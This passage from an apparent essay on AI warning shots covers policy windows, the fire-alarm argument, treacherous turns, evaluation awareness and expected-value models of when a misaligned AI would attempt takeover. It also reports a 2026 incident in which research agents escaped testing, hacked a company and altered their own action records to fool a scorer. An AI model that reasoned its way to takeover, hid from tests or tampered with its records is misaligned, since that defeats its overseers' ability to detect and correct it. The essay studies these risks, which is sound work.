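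The amount of harm an event causes is a poor predictor of the response, as in AI Impacts' catalogue. Covid-19 killed millions and the resulting treaty is still unfinished, while gene splicing had hurt nobody when biologists paused it. A clear cause and a ready remedy did not guarantee action either, since Davis-Besse and the near miss at Dulles had both.

It may matter more whether the people who understood the warning could act on it. The biologists who feared the experiments were doing them, so they could stop. The engineer who worked out what the stuck valve meant could only write memos, and United's pilots could not change the FAA's wording. If this is right, an AI incident should have the most effect on the developer responsible for it, and OpenAI did change its practices faster than any government changed the law. But these cases are all well known, and a warning that people ignored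 without a disaster following would probably not be in the table.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why governments suddenly act on problems they have neglected for years. In his account, people must recognise the problem, experts must have a workable solution ready, and the politics must be favourable, for example because public opinion has shifted or new leaders have taken office. When these conditions coincide, they open a policy window, a short period in which major change is possible. Policy entrepreneurs, who keep a proposal ready, must then use the window to present it as the answer.

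An opportunity for new policy can arise without an accident. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 100 million users within two months and made politicians pay attention to AI. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about its risks, European legislators amended their draft AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. But governments made no binding international agreement, and the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park produced only declarations.

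In the ozone case, the policy entrepreneurs included George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, and Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme. Shultz found the science convincing and helped win over an administration that generally disliked regulation. Tolba brokered compromises between governments.

Kingdon's account is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because after a law passes a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some helpful politics. But it usefully predicts that governments will tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready, even if it does not fit the problem. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians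 could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

Researchers interested in AI governance have compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, along with earlier epidemics, to see when a warning leads to a treaty. They suggest five conditions:

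- an existing institution with enough expertise and standing to bring governments together;
- clear attribution, meaning strong evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly.

Chernobyl had all five. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff understood reactors and could draft treaties. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree, during the Cold War, on who should host the talks. Negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years, although it was far more complicated. The Mine Ban Treaty took only 14 months because governments used an unusually fast procedure, so an existing institution may save less time than the nuclear case suggests.

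The evidence for the full list is thin. If each condition is either present or absent, there are

2⁵ = 32

possible combinations, and four main cases can cover at most four of them. Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in several ways at once, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. The ozone case also fits less well than it first appears, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the hole or companies had substitutes for every use of CFCs. So either clear attribution is unnecessary or a convincing theory can take its place. Nor does a treaty always need a warning event, since governments agreed to keep Antarctica peaceful without waiting for a disaster there.

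The researchers describe the conditions as a rough map and expect AI to do badly on most of them. There is no AI agency comparable to the IAEA, and the leading countries are rivals. Attribution could also be difficult. If an AI system disrupted a stock market, investigators would have to decide whether to blame the model, the company using it, or someone who had manipulated it. The researchers therefore expect narrow agreements after particular incidents instead of one large treaty. After SARS, governments similarly corrected the reporting rule that had failed and left the rest of the system mostly alone.

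### Criteria for judging an AI warning

Some supporters of an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have drawn up a more demanding list. They wanted to know whether any warning would persuade governments to agree to a halt. In their view, the event would have to be:

- likely to happen at all;
- timely, so that there is still a chance to prevent something worse;
- visceral, so that it makes a strong impression;
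- sudden, so that people do not get used to it gradually;
- unexpected, so that people have to revise their beliefs;
- attributed to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible;
- followed by a backlash against AI development instead of enthusiasm for it;
- matched by a policy that already has well-placed supporters.

A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would be visceral and sudden, but it might not be a timely warning, because governments could be overwhelmed by the disease while AI companies carried on much as before. Tracing the pandemic to AI would be even harder. Scientists still do not know where Covid-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. The company that ran the model could search its records, but it might not have kept the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them. The attacker could also have split the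 work between several accounts, or used a downloaded model that leaves no records with any company. Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, a backlash would be uncertain, because doctors would be using AI to develop treatments.

An attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water, would be easier to attribute. Investigators might recognise an AI agent by how fast it worked, or the company running the model might detect the attack. Such attacks are also likely, since criminals and governments were carrying them out before capable AI agents existed. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and drivers queued for petrol. This made a bigger impression on the public than the 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine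 for a few hours. People probably react more to long disruption near home than to technical sophistication.

People have expected cyberattacks for years and might get used to each increase in severity. They might also conclude that they need better AI to defend themselves. If a hostile country were behind an attack, they would probably blame the country rather than the technology. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Nobody has confirmed whether the attackers used AI, so it's hard to say whether this was a warning about AI.

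Requiring every criterion makes success look unlikely. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight, and the criteria were independent, it would meet them all with probability

0.8⁸ ≈ 17 per cent.

This probably understates the chances. The criteria are related, since a visceral event is more likely to cause a backlash, and some may be unnecessary. There may also be more than one event. If ten independent events each had a 17 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 84 per cent.

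The Hugging Face incident meets some of the criteria well. It happened while people could still shut the agents down, it seemed sudden to the public, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility eight days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. But it was not very visceral, because nobody was hurt and most people would not have noticed any effect.

The incident was partly unexpected to sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, but safety researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour for years. The backlash was mixed, since OpenAI at first emphasised its models' skills and only later supported slowing down. Better monitoring was a ready policy that OpenAI could adopt immediately, but Bearman was still asking for regulation to cover models that companies use only internally.

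The incident led OpenAI to lock away a model and delay some of its research, even though it caused little visible harm. Visceral harm may matter less when the audience is small, expert and able to act. The criteria were written with a government-enforced halt in mind, and the incident has not led to one so far.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky made his fire-alarm argument several years before ChatGPT. It starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had people fill in a questionnaire in a room while smoke came in. According to *Bystander Apathy*, an account of the research, 75 per cent of people who were alone reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent of participants reported it.

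If three people each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one would do so with probability

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98 per cent.

The 38 per cent comes from eight groups, and a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College confirms that someone reported the smoke in three of them. The sample is small, but the difference is far too big to be chance. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people do not want to look frightened, so they act calm and watch the others, who are also acting calm. Another explanation is that each person hopes somebody else will take responsibility.

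Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is usually weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows the others heard the alarm too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks people who want to postpone work on AI safety are waiting for a similar signal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. He gives several reasons why no such signal will come.

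Major inventions can look distant even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Everyone else knew less, so they had even less chance of seeing the invention coming. Progress depends on the people who know most, and a typical expert may not know what those people have worked out.

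Researchers also judge the future by how hard their work is today. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier. But researchers at the frontier always work on problems that are still difficult, so they can never tell from their own experience that AGI is close.

He also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had any real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a score of 80 to 90 per cent on a test of language understanding, where the best result was then 50 to 60 per cent. Within months, a new method reached about 70 per cent.

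Finally, any achievement can be explained away as not requiring general intelligence. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky noted that leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near only if they could see how to build it themselves, stopped finding their work difficult, or were deeply impressed by an AI's intelligence in conversation. He argued that by then it would be too late for a warning.

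Some of this has held up well. AI models now converse fluently, and people still disagree about what that proves. Part of his evidence was weaker than it looked, though. He cited a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 44 years, but the estimate rose to 121 years when the question was about every occupation. He took this as a sign that they were guessing and giving socially acceptable answers. But those asked about every occupation had first answered questions about several particular ones, which may have led them to give a later date.

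The argument is also about more than forecasting. People might come to agree that AGI is dangerous even if nobody can tell how close it is, and the examples of Wright and Fermi don't rule that out.

### Concern without an alarm

Grace (2021) accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing as well. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some accounts say that diners were reluctant to leave before finishing or paying for their meals, though Grace is unsure how good the evidence is.

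She thinks people usually respond to danger in stages. For example, one person asks whether the others can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. The fear of looking silly slows this down but does not stop it. She finds no single alarm in the histories of climate change, the ozone hole, gene splicing or Covid-19, yet people worried about all of them and often acted. She advises looking at the available evidence and allowing for a bias towards staying calm, rather than assuming that the evidence will never get clearer.

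One reply to Grace is that people may have handled some other dangers badly partly because there were no alarms for them. Gradual concern can also take a long time to produce action. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first prediction about CFCs, and AI developers can train many generations of models in that time.

The smoke experiment may not apply to more obvious emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of videos of real public conflicts. At least one bystander intervened in about 90 per cent of them, and intervention was most likely when the most bystanders were present. People can easily recognise a fight, whereas smoke might be steam. An AI agent breaking a rule is more like the smoke, because observers have to decide what it means.

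Events since 2021 fit Grace's account somewhat better than Yudkowsky's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but that surveys showed most Americans wanted government rules for AI. By September, the heads of three competing companies had called for slower development. No single event produced agreement about the danger, but talking about it in public became much easier. This could still be too little or too late, as Yudkowsky would argue.

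Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke sets off the siren, so the people who leave the building do not have to defend their own judgement. OpenAI's new rule for severe monitoring alerts works the same way. An employee who stops a test because of an alert is following a procedure, which makes it harder to accuse them of panicking.

### Disagreement about what counts as a warning

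The first section's point that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer. He was replying to people who say they will worry about AI deception once a model deceives someone without doing serious harm. They rarely specify what this would look like, so in practice they haven't committed to changing their minds in response to any particular evidence.

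An early failure is also likely to look ridiculous. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. It had no way to carry out the threats, so people made jokes and songs about them and got used to them. Gwern compares this to a small child who threatens to kill an adult. The child's threat is funny because nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody knows whether the same is true of AI models. He adds that some people take the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war almost happened, while others take them as proof that it was never likely. The second view fits Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people often treat a lucky escape as a success.

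People can avoid the circularity by describing an event before it happens. Observers can check whether "an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's computers" has occurred, even if they disagree about its importance. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that deciding on a response in advance could also protect people from panic and from their own incentives later. The essay quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying he would support much stronger action on AI if there were "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". He later joined the calls to slow down, but because he had not said what evidence would be enough, nobody can tell whether the events of 2026 met his condition or he changed his standard.

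Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that people who hope for a warning shot are hoping for a disaster, and that it would not work as a warning. She imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty software update, while relatives suspected murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore concludes that campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand so that people will recognise such an event.

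Her scenario is deliberately confusing, and investigators could solve some cases much faster. The Hugging Face agents left behind passwords, messages and written reasoning, which made their part in the attack hard to deny. But OpenAI held most of that evidence, and a company that feared being sued over thousands of deaths would have a strong reason to withhold such evidence. Elmore's conclusion about preparation seems right either way and agrees with Kingdon's account. After a disaster, people without an explanation of their own will probably accept the first plausible one they hear.

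### How a warning gets absorbed

When a company retrains a model until a bad behaviour becomes rare, it removes the visible problem and much of the pressure to find the cause. The fixes OpenAI made before restarting its tests in July probably had a similar effect.

People also get used to warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one form of this in *The Lemoine Effect*, another online resource for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, and people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares think he was probably wrong. They argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm first, before the technology justifies it, and that others are right to dismiss it. But people then remember the claim as foolish and keep dismissing it after the technology has changed.

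Habituation could greatly reduce the value of repeated warnings. In the earlier calculation, ten events with a 17 per cent chance each gave an 84 per cent chance that at least one would be acted on. If every ignored event halved the chance for the next, that figure would fall to about 30 per cent. But habituation is not inevitable. Model escapes had been a familiar worry for years before July 2026, and the Hugging Face incident still got attention.

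A warning about AI can be used to argue for more AI. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking operation. The company argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, companies would similarly argue that they had to hurry to build AI that could stop the next pandemic. This kind of argument is sometimes right. Hugging Face noticed its intruders through AI monitoring and used an AI model to analyse what they had done. But the argument is stronger for giving defenders access to existing models than for building more powerful ones as fast as possible, since attackers may get those too.

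Military demonstrations are even less likely to lead to restraint. Ukraine's General Staff says ground robots have cut casualties among its troops by up to 30 per cent, and most governments that see this will want robots of their own.

The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 alarmed Americans and clearly led to more investment. Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, but the satellite made the threat feel real. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled from its level before the launch. Sputnik was sudden, surprising and easy to attribute, and a policy response was ready. It did not produce a backlash against the technology, because Americans were afraid of falling behind. If a Chinese rival of an American company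 caused an impressive AI accident, some politicians would respond in the same way.

### Leaders whose own lives are at risk

Some people who work on AI risk think these histories give too pessimistic a picture. In most of them, politicians could wait for a disaster because they were unlikely to die in it. If AI could kill everyone, they would be in as much danger as anyone else. On this view, leaders who understood the threat would treat it like a possible war and would not need thousands of deaths to persuade them, just as governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. Campaigners would mainly have to get leaders' attention and explain the danger, rather than hope for an accident.

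Supporters of this view also say that public concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and that anger about lost jobs could create support for restricting AI even without an accident. That is plausible, but rules written to protect jobs might do little about the risk of losing control of AI.

One objection is that people respond to what they can see and feel, so an abstract argument will not persuade most leaders to act, even if their lives are at stake. Realistic scenarios, films or games might partly solve this. A more basic problem is that leaders have to believe the danger is real, and they will hear from experts who disagree.

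The nuclear example also shows that leaders may believe a warning and still not hold back. Governments that understood the bomb early hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details, and each built a large arsenal. Their leaders feared nuclear war, but they also feared facing a nuclear-armed rival without nuclear weapons of their own. A leader who thinks that powerful AI can be controlled has the same reason to want it first. Leaders would have a stronger reason for restraint if they believed that nobody, including their own scientists, could control it, because building it could then kill them along with everyone else.

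## Why a dangerous AI system might give no warning

Some researchers expect the most dangerous AI systems to cause no smaller accidents first, for three reasons. A misaligned system might hide its aims until it could overcome human opposition. A system might gain dangerous abilities between one test and the next. Safety methods that had worked on every weaker system might also fail for the first time on one too powerful for people to stop. The evidence for each reason is different, and a reader can accept one without the others.

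### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which people learn from AI accidents and end up worse off. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone kills civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox. It behaves better as its intelligence grows, so they release it. The system then makes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong enough to win.

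The early accidents in this scenario come from incompetence, which more intelligence fixes. They therefore provide very little evidence about the danger from a competent system with the wrong aims, just as sprained ankles at the Texas City refinery provided little evidence about the risk of an explosion.

A dangerous AI system might deliberately give no warning, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "strategic betrayal" in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A misaligned system has a reason to look aligned, because people who discover the misalignment will usually shut it down or modify it, and either could stop it from achieving its aims.

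Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that needs no early deception. A system whose goal is to please its sponsor gives helpful answers and makes money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this better. In another scenario, a system deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. Engineers shut it down, think they have learned something and put more trust in its successor, which has similar goals. Such a fake precursor event would mislead the people who investigated it carefully.

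Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, compares the problem to a mutiny. Morale falls gradually and support grows one sailor at a time, but the mutineers keep quiet until enough sailors have joined them, so a captain who distrusts the crew is unlikely to see a small mutiny first. Kokotajlo argues that if AI systems can deceive people and judge whether a takeover would work before they are able to take over the world, their first attempt will probably succeed, even if all three abilities grow smoothly.

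### When an attempt is worth the risk

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows when concealment would leave people without a warning. Suppose that a system gains G if an attempt to seize power succeeds and loses L if it fails, both compared with continuing to behave. If the chance of success is q, the attempt is worthwhile on average when

qG > (1 − q)L, which means q > L / (G + L).

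If L is nine times G, the system waits until its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it then acts at once, people have only about a 1 in 10 chance of seeing a failed attempt. If L is a quarter of G, the system acts when its chance of success reaches 20 per cent, and four out of five first attempts fail.

AI systems also produce warnings when they overestimate their chances and fail. A system that puts its chance of success at 90 per cent when it is really 50 per cent will fail half the time. Such an error is quite plausible, because AI models are much better at some tasks than others. A system could be excellent at hacking but poor at predicting how people will react.

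Impatience has a similar effect. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that earns a reward r in each period and faces a probability p of shutdown in each period. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. If it leaves people in control, its expected total reward is

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the system seizes control, it gets γr / (1 − γ) minus a one-off loss C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, it gets about 50r if it doesn't seize control and about 99r − C if it does, so it does better by seizing control if C is less than about 49r.

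Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, so his model cannot produce a warning. It is easy to add failure. Suppose that an attempt costs nothing in itself but that a failed one leads to immediate shutdown. The system then needs q × 99r to exceed what it would get by leaving people in control:

| Chance of shutdown in each period | Expected reward under human control | Chance of success needed |
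|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | 92% |
| 1% | 50r | 51% |
| 10% | 9r | 9% |

A system that is likely to be switched off soon has little to lose, so it acts even when its odds of success are poor, and people probably catch it. AI companies replace their models often, which is a reason to expect clumsy early attempts. But a model might not resist replacement if its successor would pursue the same aims. The calculation also compares acting now only with never acting, and leaves out the option of waiting. If the system's chances are improving, it may do better to wait even when acting now would be better than never acting.

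Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI system would reason like this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in agents that learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds. The worlds contained a signal that stood for an observer, and the rewards favoured misbehaving when the observer could no longer intervene. No agent learned to do so, although the researchers could easily create similar behaviour on purpose by tampering with the training data or training agents to imitate examples. The result is mildly reassuring about simple agents, but it is little evidence about models that can read about their own tests, as the ExploitGym agents did.

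### Deception for smaller prizes

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks people will see plenty of deception before any system could take over. Humans lie to get money or avoid work, and other humans often catch them. He expects the same from AI systems. For example, a cleaning robot might sweep dust under a rug even though its owner would object, or a system running a company might embezzle from it.

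Kokotajlo replied that small deceptions would also be risky. A chief executive whose AI system stole money would try to get it back and might shut the system down, so a system with larger aims would have a reason not to steal. Shah answered that the same reasoning would prove that no human ever deceives another until they can take over the world.

Shah also gave rough probabilities, assuming that progress would be gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. He put the chance of some minor harm at 95 per cent, of acts comparable to crimes at 90 per cent, and of major damage that would be huge news at 60 per cent. But he gave only a 20 per cent chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed less than it first seemed, since both thought that the first takeover attempt might succeed. Shah expected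 lesser events to make people much more careful, while Kokotajlo expected only a moderate increase in caution. The response to the Hugging Face attack fits Kokotajlo's expectation somewhat better because it was mostly voluntary, although some of the steps taken were costly.

In the threshold model, small lies are common when getting caught has minor consequences, such as the developer adjusting the model and carrying on. A developer that punished lies more severely would see fewer of them, but the remaining ones would be those most likely to succeed. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that penalising a system for lying may teach it "don't tell lies that would get detected" instead of honesty, and may also show it which lies people can detect.

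Carlsmith expects warning shots from weaker systems, which are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them. But he expects fewer warning shots as systems improve, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. People might see the bad behaviour fade and conclude that a lack of intelligence had caused it. He adds that the period of clumsy attempts to gain power could be very short or never happen, because understanding why power is useful may require much the same awareness as understanding how to avoid getting caught.

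Another researcher, Evan Hubinger, is pessimistic because AI systems may be so alike. A company can run many copies of one model. If that model is deceptive, all the copies are, and they might coordinate and act at the same moment. But coordination also creates evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages and files for investigators. Copies of a more capable model might need fewer messages, or none, if each could work out what the others would do.

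### Models that recognise a test

A system can hide from a test without planning to. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too quickly. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if the rate had increased. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to do the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them got through. The organisms did not know they were being tested, but they evolved this way because the program deleted faster mutants that behaved the same way everywhere.

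Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested. Recent models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. In some experiments, models behaved better when they recognised the test. This makes a good test result less informative about how a model behaves in ordinary use, though it does not prove that the model has hidden aims, since people also drive more carefully during a driving test.

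Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, and a misaligned one fails it 80 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent.

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test nine times out of ten and always behaves well when it does. It fails only 8 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to just over 9. The developer has run the same test and got the same result, but has learned almost nothing. (The next section covers how far current tests can serve as alarms.)

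A dangerous AI system might try to look safer than it is. Carlsmith points out that planes and nuclear plants never do this. Similarly, the O-rings on the space shuttle were damaged whether or not anyone inspected them.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of how AI agents conceal things outside a planned experiment. Some agents altered records of their own actions because they thought an automated scorer would check those records. This fits Shah's view well, because the agents deceived for something as small as a test score, long before they could have taken over anything, and investigators found out. No scorer was checking how the agents had got their flags, and systems that misjudge their situation this badly are unlikely to wait patiently for the right moment.

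The agents were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI received the alert that exposed them. Investigators learned what the agents were trying to do largely by reading their chains of thought, but later models may not reason in text that people can follow. If developers train a model not to write down bad plans, it may learn to carry them out without writing them down.

Even a large number of such incidents would also be limited evidence, because investigators can count only the deceptions they discover. The events of 2026 are strong evidence that some misaligned behaviour comes to light early, which counts against the claim that there will be no warnings at all. But they are weaker evidence about a more capable system that has a reason to wait before misbehaving.

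### Abilities that arrive between tests

Even an honest system could take its developers by surprise. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the spring, the foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the puzzles but the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent in September. Someone who checked only in March and September would have seen AI go from almost complete failure to solving most of the test.

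Over roughly the same period, a broader measure rose steadily. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is an increase of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured since 2024.

The two results are compatible, because a steady improvement in a basic skill can cause a jump in a task that needs many steps. Suppose that a task has 20 steps and that a model must get every one right. If its chance of getting each step right is s, its chance of completing the task is s²⁰:

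| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

A developer who tracks only success on the whole task would see almost no progress and then rapid progress, with less warning than if they had tracked the individual steps. Dangerous tasks with many steps, such as a long cyberattack, may follow this pattern, so steady progress on a general index does not guarantee that a particular dangerous ability will arrive gradually. An index that combines many tests also smooths out jumps in any one of them.

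An ability can appear without a new model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent with one set of software around it and 99.9 per cent with another, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A developer that tests a model with one set of tools may therefore underestimate what it can do with another.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that harm may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI system that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. The analogy is a good reason not to expect proportional harm, but it leaves out the many useful and harmful things a system could do long before it could kill everyone, and the Hugging Face attack was one of them.

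### Gradual progress and slow adoption

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that progress will probably be more gradual than this. Before anyone builds an AI system that can do something extraordinary, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly worse. Many companies are competing to find improvements, so a large and valuable one is unlikely to stay undiscovered for long. Large jumps are more likely in abilities that few people have been trying to improve. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly fit this argument. Claude Opus 5's score in July fell between the two extremes, but the whole rise took only about six months.

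Carlsmith quotes an optimistic argument from another researcher, Ben Garfinkel. If the danger is real and progress is gradual, people should notice failures well before they become catastrophic, and they will presumably stop building systems that keep failing in frightening ways. Carlsmith thinks this relies too much on people responding sensibly. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. He also points out that progress can be continuous and still fast. If abilities double every few months, researchers may have very little time between the first clear failure and a system they cannot control.

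Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect slow adoption to give people time to catch problems, because they think the speed at which people put AI to use is what matters. In their view, organisations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where a mistake could kill someone. Hospitals and power companies have to satisfy regulators, train staff and rebuild their procedures. A model that suddenly becomes much more capable therefore does not immediately get control of anything important, and people can find many of its faults while its role is still limited.

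This is probably right about much of the economy. But slow adoption gives less protection against accidents at the companies that develop AI, which can use a new model as soon as it exists. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the research model behind most of the July attack, and the model needed only a fast connection to the outside and some carelessly stored passwords.

OpenAI sees the development of powerful AI as a series of steps, and has defended releasing models in stages so that the company and the public can learn from each one what to correct before the next. Real users try things that testers don't think of, and mistakes do less harm while models are weak. If a developer kept its models secret for years and then released a very capable one, it would have had less practice at correcting problems, and everyone else would have had none.

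OpenAI also earns money from releasing models, so it has a reason to find this argument convincing. The July incident supports only part of the argument. OpenAI learned a great deal from a real failure, more than it could have from theory. But the failure happened during internal testing, and the company's response included delaying a release. People can learn from working with real systems without selling them to the public.

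### The first attempt that matters

Gradual progress would not fully answer Yudkowsky's main argument. He says people will at some point run AI systems that could kill everyone if they tried, and whatever keeps those systems safe will have to work the first time. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, calls this the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve the problem if they had unlimited retries, the way science usually solves things.

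He restated the argument in 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), using examples of people who had prepared carefully and still failed. NASA, for example, built its Viking 1 Mars lander so that engineers could correct faults by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, so they lost it for good.

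NASA's $813 million Mars Observer stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during 11 months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, a good understanding of the physics, and test chambers on Earth, but no test had reproduced those 11 months.

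Yudkowsky thinks the gap between testing and reality will be much larger for AI than for other technologies. Developers can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone, so their experiments will always differ in that way from the situation they care about. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, when both an honest person and a patient thief would return the ten.

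Carlsmith gives a related reason why learning from accidents may stop working. The harm from a bridge collapse or a plane crash is limited and does not spread. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can become harder to contain as it spreads, and so might a power-seeking AI system that can copy itself. Aviation became safe by learning from a long series of accidents, but a laboratory storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone could not become safe that way.

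Critics reply that Yudkowsky gives too little weight to what people can learn beforehand. Christiano accuses him of switching between the claim that people must succeed at the first critical try and the claim that they cannot learn from failures before it. Sam Marks, another researcher, thinks the phrase "first critical try" downplays trial and error when the stakes are lower. The second claim would clearly be false, but Yudkowsky rejects it in the 2026 essay, and *AGI Ruin* already allowed that people could gather information from weaker systems. His claim is that they will not learn enough. Some critics prefer to call the dangerous system the last of many tries instead of the first. That is fair, but it does not settle how much people will have learned from the earlier ones.

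In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith argues that any action that could end in extinction has to go right the first time, even a small experiment near a supervolcano, but that this is not worrying if failure is very unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, as they did when they landed on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. The argument about AI therefore depends on how similar safer conditions can be to the dangerous ones. Concealment reduces that similarity, because the system behaves differently while it is weak.

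He also asks whether there has to be a first critical try at all. He ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly the ability to disempower all humans, and describes four ways AI systems could have one:

- a single system could take over alone;
- several systems could take over if they coordinated;
- several could disempower people by seeking power at around the same time without coordinating;
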